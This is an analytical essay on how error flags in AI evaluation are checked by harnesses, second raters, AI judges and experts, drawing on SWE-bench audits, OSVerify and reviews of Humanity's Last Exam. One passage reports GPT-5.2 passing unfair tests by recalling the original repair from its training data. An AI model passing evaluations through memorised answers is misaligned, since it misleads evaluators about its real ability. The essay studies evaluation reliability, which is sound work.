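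Experts were needed in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems. For example, a problem might guarantee that a network contains a route visiting every point exactly once, and checking that guarantee can be harder than solving the problem. Expert programmers later inspected a random sample of 600 counterexamples and found all of them valid, so the true share of invalid counterexamples is probably below 0.5%. But Shi and colleagues ran the agent on programs that the official tests had already shown to be wrong, so the sample provides little evidence of how often such a system would reject a correct program.

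The programs that raters judge often come without an exact list of legal inputs or a reference solution. If the specification is a paragraph of ordinary English, someone has to write the validator and perhaps the reference solution too. That is hardly worthwhile for a single answer. It may be worthwhile for a task that many models will attempt, because the same software can check every flag on it.

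### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can be unfair even if it gives the same result on every run and the reference solution passes it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found many such tests in the set of 500 tasks that had survived the company's earlier screening. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task, and another team checked every issue they flagged. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

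In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code, show type information in diagrams. The tests imported `get_annotation`, a function that the original developers had written for their repair but whose name didn't appear in the bug report. A repair that displayed the types correctly but used another name would fail with an import error.

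In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One came from sympy, a mathematics library. The original developers had fixed three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

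OpenAI selected the 138 tasks because a capable model kept failing them. Unfair tests cause failures, so these tasks were bound to include a larger share of unfair tests than the whole benchmark, and the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the overall share would be 16.4%. The true share may be higher, because a model can pass an unfair test by reproducing the original repair from its training data. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it.

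Running the reference solution would have caught neither the pylint fault nor the sympy one. The original pylint repair contains `get_annotation`, and the original sympy repair fixes all three faults, so both pass. Running the test on several correct solutions written independently would help, because some would lack the function that the pylint test imports, and the resulting errors would draw attention to the test. With only one reference, an adjudicator has to read the test and ask whether a program could meet the whole specification and still fail.

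That reading takes a lot of work for large programs. Six engineers reviewing each of 138 tasks makes at least 828 reviews, not counting the second team's. Raters' tests may be easier to judge and more often fair, because a rater would write a test for one output with the specification at hand, while the developers of pylint and sympy wrote their tests to protect their own repairs. There seems to be no published measurement of how often raters' tests are unfair.

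### Failures that happen by chance

Some tests fail occasionally even when the program is correct, perhaps because they depend on timing, random numbers or a network connection. If such a test fails by chance in 2% of runs, and the harness confirms a flag only after three failures in three runs, the test will produce a false confirmation about 8 times in a million (0.02³).

The same rule would reject nearly every flag on a real but intermittent bug. If a bug appears in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing it three times in a row is 2.7% (0.3³). A program that gives wrong answers that often is seriously broken if the specification requires the right answer every time. The harness should therefore run the test more times and require only enough failures to rule out chance, rather than a failure in every run.

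| Failures required to confirm the flag | Sound program, test fails by chance in 2% of runs | Real bug that appears in 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 run | 2% | 30% |
| At least 1 in 3 runs | 5.9% | 65.7% |
| 3 in 3 runs | 0.0008% | 2.7% |
| At least 3 in 20 runs | 0.7% | 96.5% |
| At least 4 in 20 runs | 0.06% | 89.3% |

Requiring three failures in twenty runs is much more likely to confirm this bug than requiring three in three, and a false confirmation is still unlikely. The harness can stop at the third failure, which takes about ten runs on average for a bug that appears in 30% of them. The extra runs take almost no time for a median function, but they may be impractical for a test that takes an hour.

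The figures in the table assume that the runs are independent and that someone knows how often the test fails by chance. Running the test on the reference solution gives an estimate of that rate, but a reliable estimate takes many runs. If the test fails by chance 2% of the time, it takes 149 runs to have a 95% probability of seeing at least one failure.

It is better to remove chance where possible. Codeforces requires any program that generates a hack to produce the same input every time, so the program can't, for example, base its random numbers on the clock. If the disputed program itself uses random numbers, the rater can submit the seed (the starting value that determines them) so the harness can reproduce the failure exactly.

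Other failures come from the environment in which a test runs. OpenAI reports that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail depending on the operating system or Python version. Rerunning such a test on the same machine gives the same misleading result, so the harness has to use the environment that the specification assumes.

Some bugs remain hard to trigger on demand. In the comments on the early Codeforces rules, a contestant described trying to hack a solution that used variables before giving them values. Whether such a program works depends on what is in the computer's memory, and this time it worked. Others replied that there was no reliable way to hack such solutions in an ordinary round. In a labelling scheme, the harness could run the program with a sanitizer, a tool that checks for misuse of memory and can report this kind of fault even when the output is correct.

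### Mechanical checks of formal mathematics

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. But this check only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't show whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant, so the oracle problem remains in the translation from ordinary mathematical language into Lean.

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested two mechanical ways of finding faulty statements, alongside checks by AI models. The numerical check picks values for the variables and calculates whether the two sides of an equation agree. The vacuity check looks for empty statements. For example, a theorem that begins "if n is both even and odd" can end with any conclusion, because no such n exists. The software replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still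 works. If no proof is available, it can only test whether Lean's most basic methods prove the statement immediately.

Mei and Douglas ran the checks on three existing collections of translated statements, and experts reviewed the flags. The table covers only flags on statements that the collections presented as correct, since these flags contradicted an existing label.

| Check | Collection | Flags on "correct" statements | Real defects |
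|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Beyond Compilation | 41 | 41 |
| Numerical | RLM25 | 12 | 8 |
| Vacuity | Beyond Compilation | 11 | 1 |
| Vacuity | ProofNet | 3 | 0 |
| Vacuity | RLM25 | 12 | 4 |

The numerical check was right in 49 of 53 cases, or 92%, though the paper's table lists seven defects for RLM25 and its text gives eight. The four false alarms occurred because the software had matched some names in the Lean statements to the wrong numerical functions. The vacuity check was right in only 5 of 26 cases. Many sound statements are true by definition or have a routine proof, so the software wrongly flags them as empty. But in a separate library that Mei and Douglas were building, the vacuity check found a set of contradictory assumptions that all the AI judges had missed.

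How many of these flags count as errors depends on what the translator had to do. One statement in Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems, implies that for the function e^z there is a constant C with |z| ≤ C|z|² for every real z between 0 and 1. C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which is 100 at z = 0.01 and 1,000 at z = 0.001, and keeps growing as z approaches 0, so no constant works. The original problem was therefore false, but the AI judges had approved the Lean version because it was a faithful translation.

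The numerical check flagged 41 statements in this collection. The experts attributed 37 defects to the original problem and only 8 to the translation, with some statements apparently having both. Someone who wants a library of true theorems should act on all 41 flags. But if raters are judging whether a model translated a problem faithfully, most of the flags are correct and irrelevant.

The numerical check also works only on some statements. It can't evaluate limits or infinite sums, and it may miss an equation that fails only at a few isolated points. In Beyond Compilation, it found 45 of the 61 defects that the experts confirmed. In RLM25, which comes from research projects and contains more abstract mathematics, the AI and mechanical checks together led experts to 205 defects, and the numerical check found about 4% of them. The experts reviewed only flagged statements, so neither total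 includes defects that every check missed.

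## Checking by a second rater or an AI model

When a rater flags an error but supplies no test to run, another rater or an AI model can check the flag more cheaply than an expert, though either might have missed the error without the flag.

### Why confirming an error is easier than finding it

Confirming a flagged error takes less work than finding one, because the checker only has to look in one place instead of everywhere an error could be. If step 23 of a 40-step derivation is wrong, a rater who spends two minutes on each step needs 46 minutes to get through that step, and may have stopped concentrating by then. A colleague who knows which step to read can confirm the error in two minutes. McAleese and colleagues attributed the bugs their contractors missed mainly to short reviews, and flagging the location of a bug should prevent misses of that kind.

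Pointing a second rater to the evidence doesn't give them the knowledge to judge it. If a rater flags a recommended dose as unsafe for people with kidney disease and quotes a guideline, a second rater can find the quotation but may not know whether the guideline covers this patient. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a valid critique as one that a particular verifier, with a fixed budget of effort, can uphold from the evidence attached. By this definition, a counterexample that is good evidence for a mathematician can be useless to a rater. Checkers need the option to answer "I can't tell", because otherwise they will guess.

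### How a second check goes wrong

A second rater can share the first rater's misunderstanding. For example, a rater who wrongly flags a leap-year function for returning "false" for 1900 will convince any colleague who also knows only the rule about dividing by 4.

A checker may also rely only on the claimant's own reasoning and examples when testing a claim. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges assessed answers to puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposed rule and rerun the proposer's own examples, without trying the rule on the grid held back for testing. A second rater who only repeats the first rater's calculation makes the same mistake. It is safer to show the second rater the specification and the input, ask what the result should be,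 and only then reveal what the first rater expected. For the median function, that means asking for the median of 1, 2, 3, 4. The second rater still knows which input to check, but works out the result without being swayed by the first rater's answer.

Some AI models accept claims that work is sound more readily than claims that it is flawed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) had models look for security flaws in code after reading claims about it, some of them false. Three configurations of DeepSeek's models checked false alarms against the code in about three quarters of their answers, but false assurances in only about half. When explicitly asked to check, one of these models refuted 76% of the false assurances, about the same share as for false alarms. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. Instructions to an adjudicator should therefore explicitly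 ask it to check both the flag and anything in the output that seems to answer it.

A second rater also needs to check whether a real defect justifies rejecting the repair. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 27 cases in which AI reviewers rejected a correct repair to a program. In 24 of them, the reviewer had described a real defect, so a second rater who checked only whether the defect was real would have upheld nearly all of the rejections. But the official repair had the same defect in 18 cases, and in another five the defect lay outside what the task asked for. Anthropic's Haiku model, at a high effort setting, made the opposite mistake when it accepted 28 wrong repairs, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

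### OSVerify

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, an AI system built at Stanford that works by the single-objection rule. It filters AI-written solutions to mathematical problems before experts read them. One component, the proposer, searches for errors. It reads the whole solution, then divides it into halves and quarters and examines each piece with the full text still in view. Its instructions are to quote the faulty passage, explain why it fails and what depends on it, and leave out gaps that a competent reader could fill.

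The other component, the validator, receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. Because an AI model can answer differently each time, the validator judges each error 16 times. An error's score is the share of those judgements in which it was found serious. The solution gets the highest score among its errors, and OSVerify rejects it if that score reaches a threshold.

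The researchers compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. They set the threshold for each method so that it would reject no more than 5% of sound solutions, because sound solutions to hard problems are rare and rejecting one may mean losing a discovery. The table gives the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model.

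| Problem set | Wrong / sound solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On Putnam100, voting leaves 61.6% of the wrong solutions for experts to read and OSVerify leaves 29.6%, which is 52% fewer. The average reduction over the three sets is 46%, or 57% after the researchers trained the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors. These figures count only wrong solutions. Experts must also read the sound solutions that pass, so on FirstProof-Eval their total reading falls by only about 18%. Where nearly all solutions are wrong, the percentage reduction in total reading is almost as large as the reduction for wrong solutions alone.

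The researchers chose these thresholds using the same solutions on which they measured the results, which makes both methods look better than they are. In a fairer test on Putnam100, they based the thresholds on 100 other sound solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 sound ones, while voting rejected none of either. At that threshold, OSVerify rejected a solution only if all 16 judgements upheld the same error, so all 16 must have been wrong about each of the two sound solutions. Repeating the judgement with the same model didn't prevent these two rejections because it removes only the mistakes that the model makes some of the time.

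Nie, Ye and colleagues also tested directly whether a named error is easier to judge than a whole solution. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random member of the group that should score higher outscores a random member of the other group, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives two wrong solutions error scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong solution scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a wrong solution with a sound one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

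On FirstProof-Eval, the AUROC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for named errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people labelled the solutions, but another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, decided which named errors were serious. The 0.90 therefore partly measures how far two AI models agree. Some of the proposer's errors may also have been easy to dismiss. The rejection rates in the table are better evidence because they depend on whole-solution labels that people assigned or checked.

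The researchers chose weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate problems that are too hard for the model checking them. With GPT-5 mini, OSVerify again beat voting on all three sets, though by less than three percentage points on Hard2Verify. How much a stronger model would gain on these sets is unknown. The experiments also covered only mathematics. One false step can invalidate a proof if the rest depends on it, but a single error rarely invalidates a whole summary or piece of advice.

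In a separate trial with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected, so whether the single-objection rule should mark the papers as wrong depends on what the specification asked for.

### Human verifiers

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI dataset by paying people to fool language models. Each writer received a short passage and was told whether to write a statement that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. If the model classified the statement differently from the writer, two other people classified it too. The error counted as verified if both agreed with the writer. If they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie. Writers earned a bonus only for verified errors.

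One passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" to contradict the passage, but the model classified it as following from the passage. One verifier agreed with the writer, another thought the passage left the matter open, and the third agreed with the writer.

The models' answers differed from the writers' on 18.54% of the statements, and verifiers confirmed errors on 9.52%, about half of those claimed. They confirmed 62% of claimed errors in the first round and about 49% in each of the next two, when writers faced stronger models. Claimed errors should become less trustworthy as models improve, but the researchers also raised the number of attempts allowed from five to ten, which may have encouraged weaker claims.

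In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) extended the design to other tasks, including hate speech detection. They put the average cost of writing and verifying an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 per example for two similar datasets whose writers didn't have to fool a model. They also note that the method suits tasks where it is fairly easy to tell whether the model was wrong, and that using it for written answers would need more research. ANLI is therefore a useful precedent for the procedure, but its confirmation rates may not hold for programs or medical advice.

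### What one or two confirmations are worth

Suppose 33 of every 100 flags are valid, and a second rater confirms 90% of valid flags and 15% of invalid ones. The second rater then confirms about 30 valid flags and 10 invalid ones. The table compares this with stricter rules, assuming that checkers make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Valid flags confirmed, of 33 | Invalid flags confirmed, of 67 | Share of confirmed flags that are valid | Checks needed |
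|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker confirms | 29.7 | 10.1 | 75% | 100 |
| Two checkers both confirm | 26.7 | 1.5 | 95% | 140 |
| Two confirm, with a third to break ties | 32.1 | 4.1 | 89% | 223 |

Requiring two confirmations raises the share of accepted flags that are valid from 75% to 95%, but it loses 19% of the valid flags (1 − 0.9²). It takes only 140 checks because a flag that the first checker rejects needs no second check. The tie-break rule, which ANLI used, loses 3% of the valid flags but needs more than twice as many checks as a single checker. Two confirmations may be the better choice when the labels are used to train a model, if false labels do more harm than missed errors.

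The rates of 90% and 15% are assumptions. There seems to be no published measurement for paid raters checking one another's demonstrations. A checker who answers only yes or no at the assumed rates would have an AUROC of 0.875, close to the 0.90 that OSVerify's validator achieved on named errors.

The result also depends on how many of the incoming flags are valid. In the earlier example where only 1% of outputs are wrong, about 66 of 1,478 flagged outputs contain an error. If each flagged output has one flag, requiring one confirmation would raise the valid share from 4% to 22%, and requiring two would raise it to 63%. Linux maintainers, by contrast, upheld 97% of the ReproCue reports they answered. If 97 of 100 flags are valid, a second rater with these rates would reject about ten valid flags to remove two or three false ones.

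A second confirmation is weaker evidence when the checkers share a misunderstanding. If a false flag that has fooled one checker has a 50% chance of fooling the next, instead of 15%, the share of twice-confirmed flags that are valid falls from 95% to 84%. Checkers with different backgrounds should share fewer misunderstandings.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) used AI models from different providers to check 1,309 reviews in which an AI model had correctly classed a piece of chip-design code as faulty. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged whether the reviewer's explanation identified the actual fault, and a third company's model settled disagreements. The two judges agreed on 93% of items, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance because most explanations were sound. A person then checked the 50 explanations labelled false and confirmed 48 of those labels.

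That is a good result for rejecting false explanations, but humans did not check the explanations that the judges accepted. The judges could also compare the faulty code with a correct version and see the output of a failed simulation, which an adjudicator usually can't.

### Paying raters to catch each other's mistakes

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a financial reason to check carefully. An AI model had extracted pairs of research ideas from published papers and recorded which idea performed better. Sixteen students corrected its mistakes, such as treating a high score as good on a measure where low is better. The students earned $5 per annotation. If a colleague later found an annotation wrong, the original annotator lost $3 and the colleague gained $3. New annotators reviewed 400 randomly chosen examples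 in each of four rounds, and the share they found mislabelled fell from 11% to 2.5%.

The researchers report no comparison group without the financial penalty, so its effect is unclear. Corrections in the early rounds would also have left fewer mistakes to find in later ones.

A payment like this can encourage people to overturn correct work, because calling a correct label wrong earns the colleague $3 if nobody checks the decision. Suppose a third person re-examines a share c of the overturned labels and, when the colleague was mistaken, replaces the $3 reward with a $3 penalty. A false overturning then earns 3(1 − c) − 3c = 3 − 6c dollars on average, so it pays unless the third person checks at least half of the overturned labels. With a $27 penalty, checking 10% would be enough, but one honest mistake would cost the colleague more than the pay for five annotations. A labelling scheme would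 be safer if it paid second raters the same for confirming and rejecting flags, and mixed in some flags whose correct verdict is already known.

### Errors that every checker shares

The cheapest AI checker is often the model that produced the output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested such a checker in *VeriHarness* on long office tasks, like preparing spreadsheets and legal memos. A model attempted each task ten times. One copy of the model then investigated points where the attempts disagreed, while another looked for errors in points where they all agreed. A fresh copy weighed the findings and chose the best attempt.

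The paper's worked example shows why agreement is harder to check than disagreement. Two attempts take a revenue figure of 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final version. Because the figures differ, the checker looks at the version history and resolves the discrepancy. But all three attempts give the amount in dollars when the source uses euros, and the checker can't detect that error from the attempts alone.

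Such errors were common in tasks from banking, law and consulting. Ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 917 claims, and an AI grader applying experts' criteria judged 34% of them wrong. The checker never refuted a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it upheld some errors that all ten shared. It tended to stop checking where the attempts had stopped. For about 70% of the shared errors it upheld, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error came in a later step.

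A rater's flag can direct the checker to that later step. But an AI adjudicator that shares the misconception behind the output may redo the calculation, get the same wrong answer and reject a valid flag. When Zhang and colleagues let the system write its own checking instructions from past failures, two separate runs produced a rule against treating a matching recalculation as confirmation. An adjudicator should follow that rule and check against the source or the specification. Using a model from a different developer may also help, though the nine judges in Kohli's experiment came from seven model families and still shared many errors.

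Checking the ten attempts and choosing one cost an average of $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. Correcting the chosen attempt as well cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of producing the attempts and include a discount on text the model had already processed. Without the discount, checking and choosing would have cost $5.40 with Gemini and $13.06 with Claude. Judging a single flag should be much cheaper, because each task involved ten attempts with many claims apiece. OSVerify's validator used an estimated 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to judge one proposed error 16 times, out of about 187,000 per solution for the whole system.

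## Checking by experts

Some disputes remain after checks by a harness and a second rater because settling them takes specialist knowledge. An expert may have to decide whether the specification implies the result the rater expected, whether a real fault is serious enough to change the label, or whether a specialist claim is true.

### Questions for an expert

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions that academics and other specialists wrote to test AI models. One question involves Basquin's law, which engineers use to estimate how many cycles of stress a part can survive. The answer depends on a maximum number of cycles that the question doesn't state. The official answer assumes ten million, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) points out that one million is equally standard. A rater who assumed one million could submit an error-free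 calculation that appears to prove an answer based on ten million wrong. A checker would need to know the field's conventions to see that the question allows both.

Many disputes about specifications need no such knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a coding task whose instructions specified one space, while the hidden test required two. Anyone can settle that dispute by comparing the two texts.

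An error's seriousness is harder to judge from the text alone. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, examined chatbots' answers about amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor takes fluid from around a fetus. A mistake about whether the patient's legs go in stirrups is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a mistake about how much bleeding is normal afterwards might stop a patient from calling a doctor. A rater can show that both are mistakes without knowing which is more serious.

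Specialist claims can also mislead a careful reader. Another question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, based on a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, consulted an independent expert and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that the contents of an ampoule must be used immediately. A second rater who found "1 hour" in the standard would probably have upheld the official answer.

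### Five engineers for every flagged task

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro illustrates how quickly expert reviews add up. SWE-bench Pro is a successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks, and OpenAI had recommended it after auditing SWE-bench Verified and finding many unfair tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

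An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 of them. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and search the surrounding code for conventions that might resolve an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task after training on the benchmark's aims, the types of fault and the borderline cases.

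| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

Five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews, not counting further investigation of the disagreements and uncertain cases they passed on. OpenAI doesn't report how long a review took. If each took fifty minutes, the median time McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent looking for bugs, the total would be about 1,190 hours, or 30 full-time weeks for one person. Without the filter, the same procedure would have required 3,655 reviews. But the engineers never saw the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit can't show how many of those were broken.

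A scheme that needs only a majority verdict could use fewer reviews by stopping as soon as three engineers agree. If each engineer independently recognises a broken task 90% of the time, the first three will agree in 73% of cases, and a verdict will take about 3.3 reviews on average. For 286 broken tasks, that makes about 950 reviews instead of 1,430, with the same majority verdicts. OpenAI's engineers also recorded the kind of fault and its severity, and the extra opinions are more useful for those judgements.

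The engineers formed their own judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. The reference solution could still have biased them, because an engineer who has read one working repair may come to think that the instructions require its details. It would be safer to read the instructions alone first.

The two reviews often disagreed about the type of fault in a task. When the agents named a type, the engineers' choices overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The engineers chose more types per task, and reported tests that let incomplete solutions pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI concludes that the agents' labels were conservative, but the engineers may equally have been too strict, and no third party judged the 49-task difference. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for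 a flagged task, yet 37 of the 286 flagged tasks didn't count as broken. The announcement doesn't explain how five opinions were combined into one verdict. A labelling scheme would have to set that rule before the experts start.

### Experts who miss errors

The twelve experts in *EduPanel* did something closer to adjudication than to ordinary rating. For each rating that the AI system gave a teaching video, they saw the score and the reason for it, and said how far they agreed. The researchers had planted 26 wrong ratings, each at least two points from the AI's original on a five-point scale, and had discarded any error that an expert couldn't verify from the video itself. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with 10% false alarms.

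The experts caught larger errors more often, but still caught only 55% of ratings that were four points off, the largest error the scale allows. They caught 51% of undeserved praise and 40% of undeserved criticism. The 40% figure is more relevant to false flags, which are a form of undeserved criticism. Suppose 33 of 100 flags are valid, and experts reject 40% of the false flags and 10% of the valid ones. They would uphold about 30 valid flags and 40 false ones, so only 42% of the upheld flags would be valid. The second rater in the earlier example did much better, but the rates in that example were assumed.

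Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, so these experts probably look worse than they would if they were checking a failing test. Before seeing the AI's ratings, they agreed only moderately with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Alpha rose to 0.50 after they saw the AI's ratings and reasons. They may have become more accurate, or they may only have moved towards the AI's suggestions. The answers used to measure accuracy also came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments.

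One biology video in the study contained a factual error. It placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before that division begins. The AI system detected the error. All twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts had degrees and teaching experience, but the videos they judged covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. Few people are expert in all four, so those qualified to judge the teaching may not have been qualified to judge the biology.

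Subject experts also disagree about where an error lies. Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently examine 18 AI-written solutions to physics problems. Any two agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the first step that was wrong. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%. The main cause of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then abandons it. The researchers eventually decided to count false statements made during exploration as errors, but not the abandoned approach itself.

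That suggests two precautions for flags on derivations. The specification should state whether a false statement counts if the model later drops it. The form should have the expert judge whether the step named by the rater is false. If experts had to judge whether it was the first false step, they would reject valid flags over a point that hardly affects the label.

### Doctors and fact-checkers

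A cheaper adjudicator who has to look things up may do as well as an expert who answers from memory. Cecil and Freedman compared the two on chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers marked errors in each section of the answers, and then GPT-5 did the same. Cecil and Freedman selected 834 sections, nearly all because the human annotators disagreed among themselves or with GPT-5. General practitioners and fact-checkers from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, then judged all 834.

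The doctors were told to answer from what they already knew, while the fact-checkers had to find a reliable source. In the table, "agreement" covers only the sections that two members of the same group judged. The last row is calculated from how often each group reported errors.

| | Doctors | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 21 | 156 |
| Pay per hour | $130 | $30 |
| Judgements that at first needed more research | 12% | 35% |
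| Sections marked wrong | 692 | 596 |
| Sections marked correct | 120 | 172 |
| Sections on which members of the group split | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement between two members | 81% | 67% |
| Agreement expected by chance | about 80% | about 62% |

The doctors agreed 81% of the time, which is barely more than chance. They marked about 89% of these sections as wrong, and two people who did that at random would agree 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that they were recognising the same errors. The comparison is harsh because the researchers had chosen disputed sections, but an expert adjudicator would also receive disputed cases.

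The large number of confirmed errors depends on the wording of the form's questions. The doctors found an error in 65% of cases on first reading, and in 85% once they could read the earlier annotators' comments. But for cases they had considered correct or couldn't judge, the doctors had to give a verdict "assuming the comments are correct". They then marked nearly all the cases they had been unable to judge as errors. An adjudicator's form should ask whether the flag is right, and still allow the answer "I can't tell" after the adjudicator has read the evidence.

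The doctors could also mark whether an error would hinder the patient or was too minor to matter, and the 85% includes both kinds. Counting only errors that would hinder the patient lowers the figure to about 45%. A single-objection rule that ignored severity would therefore mark nearly twice as many of these sections wrong as one that counted only those errors.

Doctors and fact-checkers who checked the same sections reached different verdicts 27% of the time. In about two thirds of those cases, the doctor saw an error and the fact-checker didn't. Doctors may have noticed things that no published source states plainly, or the comments may have persuaded them too easily. Nobody established the correct answer independently, so the study doesn't show which group was more accurate.

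Looking things up may have helped annotators find errors in the first round. By the doctors' later verdicts, medical professionals found 12% of the errors, students 22% and AI researchers 37%. Only the students and AI researchers had to consult a source. The groups saw different sections, so the comparison is rough, but a medical qualification clearly didn't make up for whatever the other annotators did differently. When a flag rests on a published guideline, it seems sensible to start with a fact-checker, who costs less than a quarter as much as a doctor, and to use a doctor for questions the guideline doesn't answer.

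### Errors in questions written by experts

Experts can miss errors when they have too little time. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), several graduate-level reviewers assessed each question, and then the organisers and expert reviewers had to approve it. But the reviewers didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes, and checking a claim about an obscure chemical reaction can easily take longer.

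FutureHouse later audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI research agent and independent specialists. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading in light of published research. Ríos (2025) reports 321 questions, with about half of the answers supported and a fifth open to interpretation. In one of FutureHouse's examples, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth was oganesson, but laboratories have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and chemists predict it would be a solid.

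The benchmark's organisers responded with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Something close to the single-objection rule therefore adds seven percentage points when the reviewers are experts, though nobody has reported how many of the extra objections were right.

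The organisers made errors more likely by accepting a question only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 70% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 285 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because models rarely give the wrong official answer. Faulty questions rise from 5% of the total to about 15%. Similarly, experts in a labelling scheme see a larger share of hard cases, because harnesses and second raters have already removed the easy ones.

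Some benchmark questions remain unresolved even with more time and more reviewers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined all 2,500 questions in the benchmark. Outside specialists judged each question, AI models attempted it eight times, and an internal team made the decision. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections. The researchers approved 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, in some cases changing only the explanation that accompanies the answer. They classified the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the benchmark, as uncertain.

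Reviewers left more answers undecided in some subjects than in others. Among biology and medicine questions that had not passed the first check, they judged 59% of the answers correct and 38% wrong, leaving few undecided. In physics they judged fewer than 30% correct and left about two thirds undecided. This difference may be partly due to the reviewers rather than the subject. Yeadon and colleagues, most of them physicists at Durham University, closely examined 99 of the benchmark's physics questions and found 16 official answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

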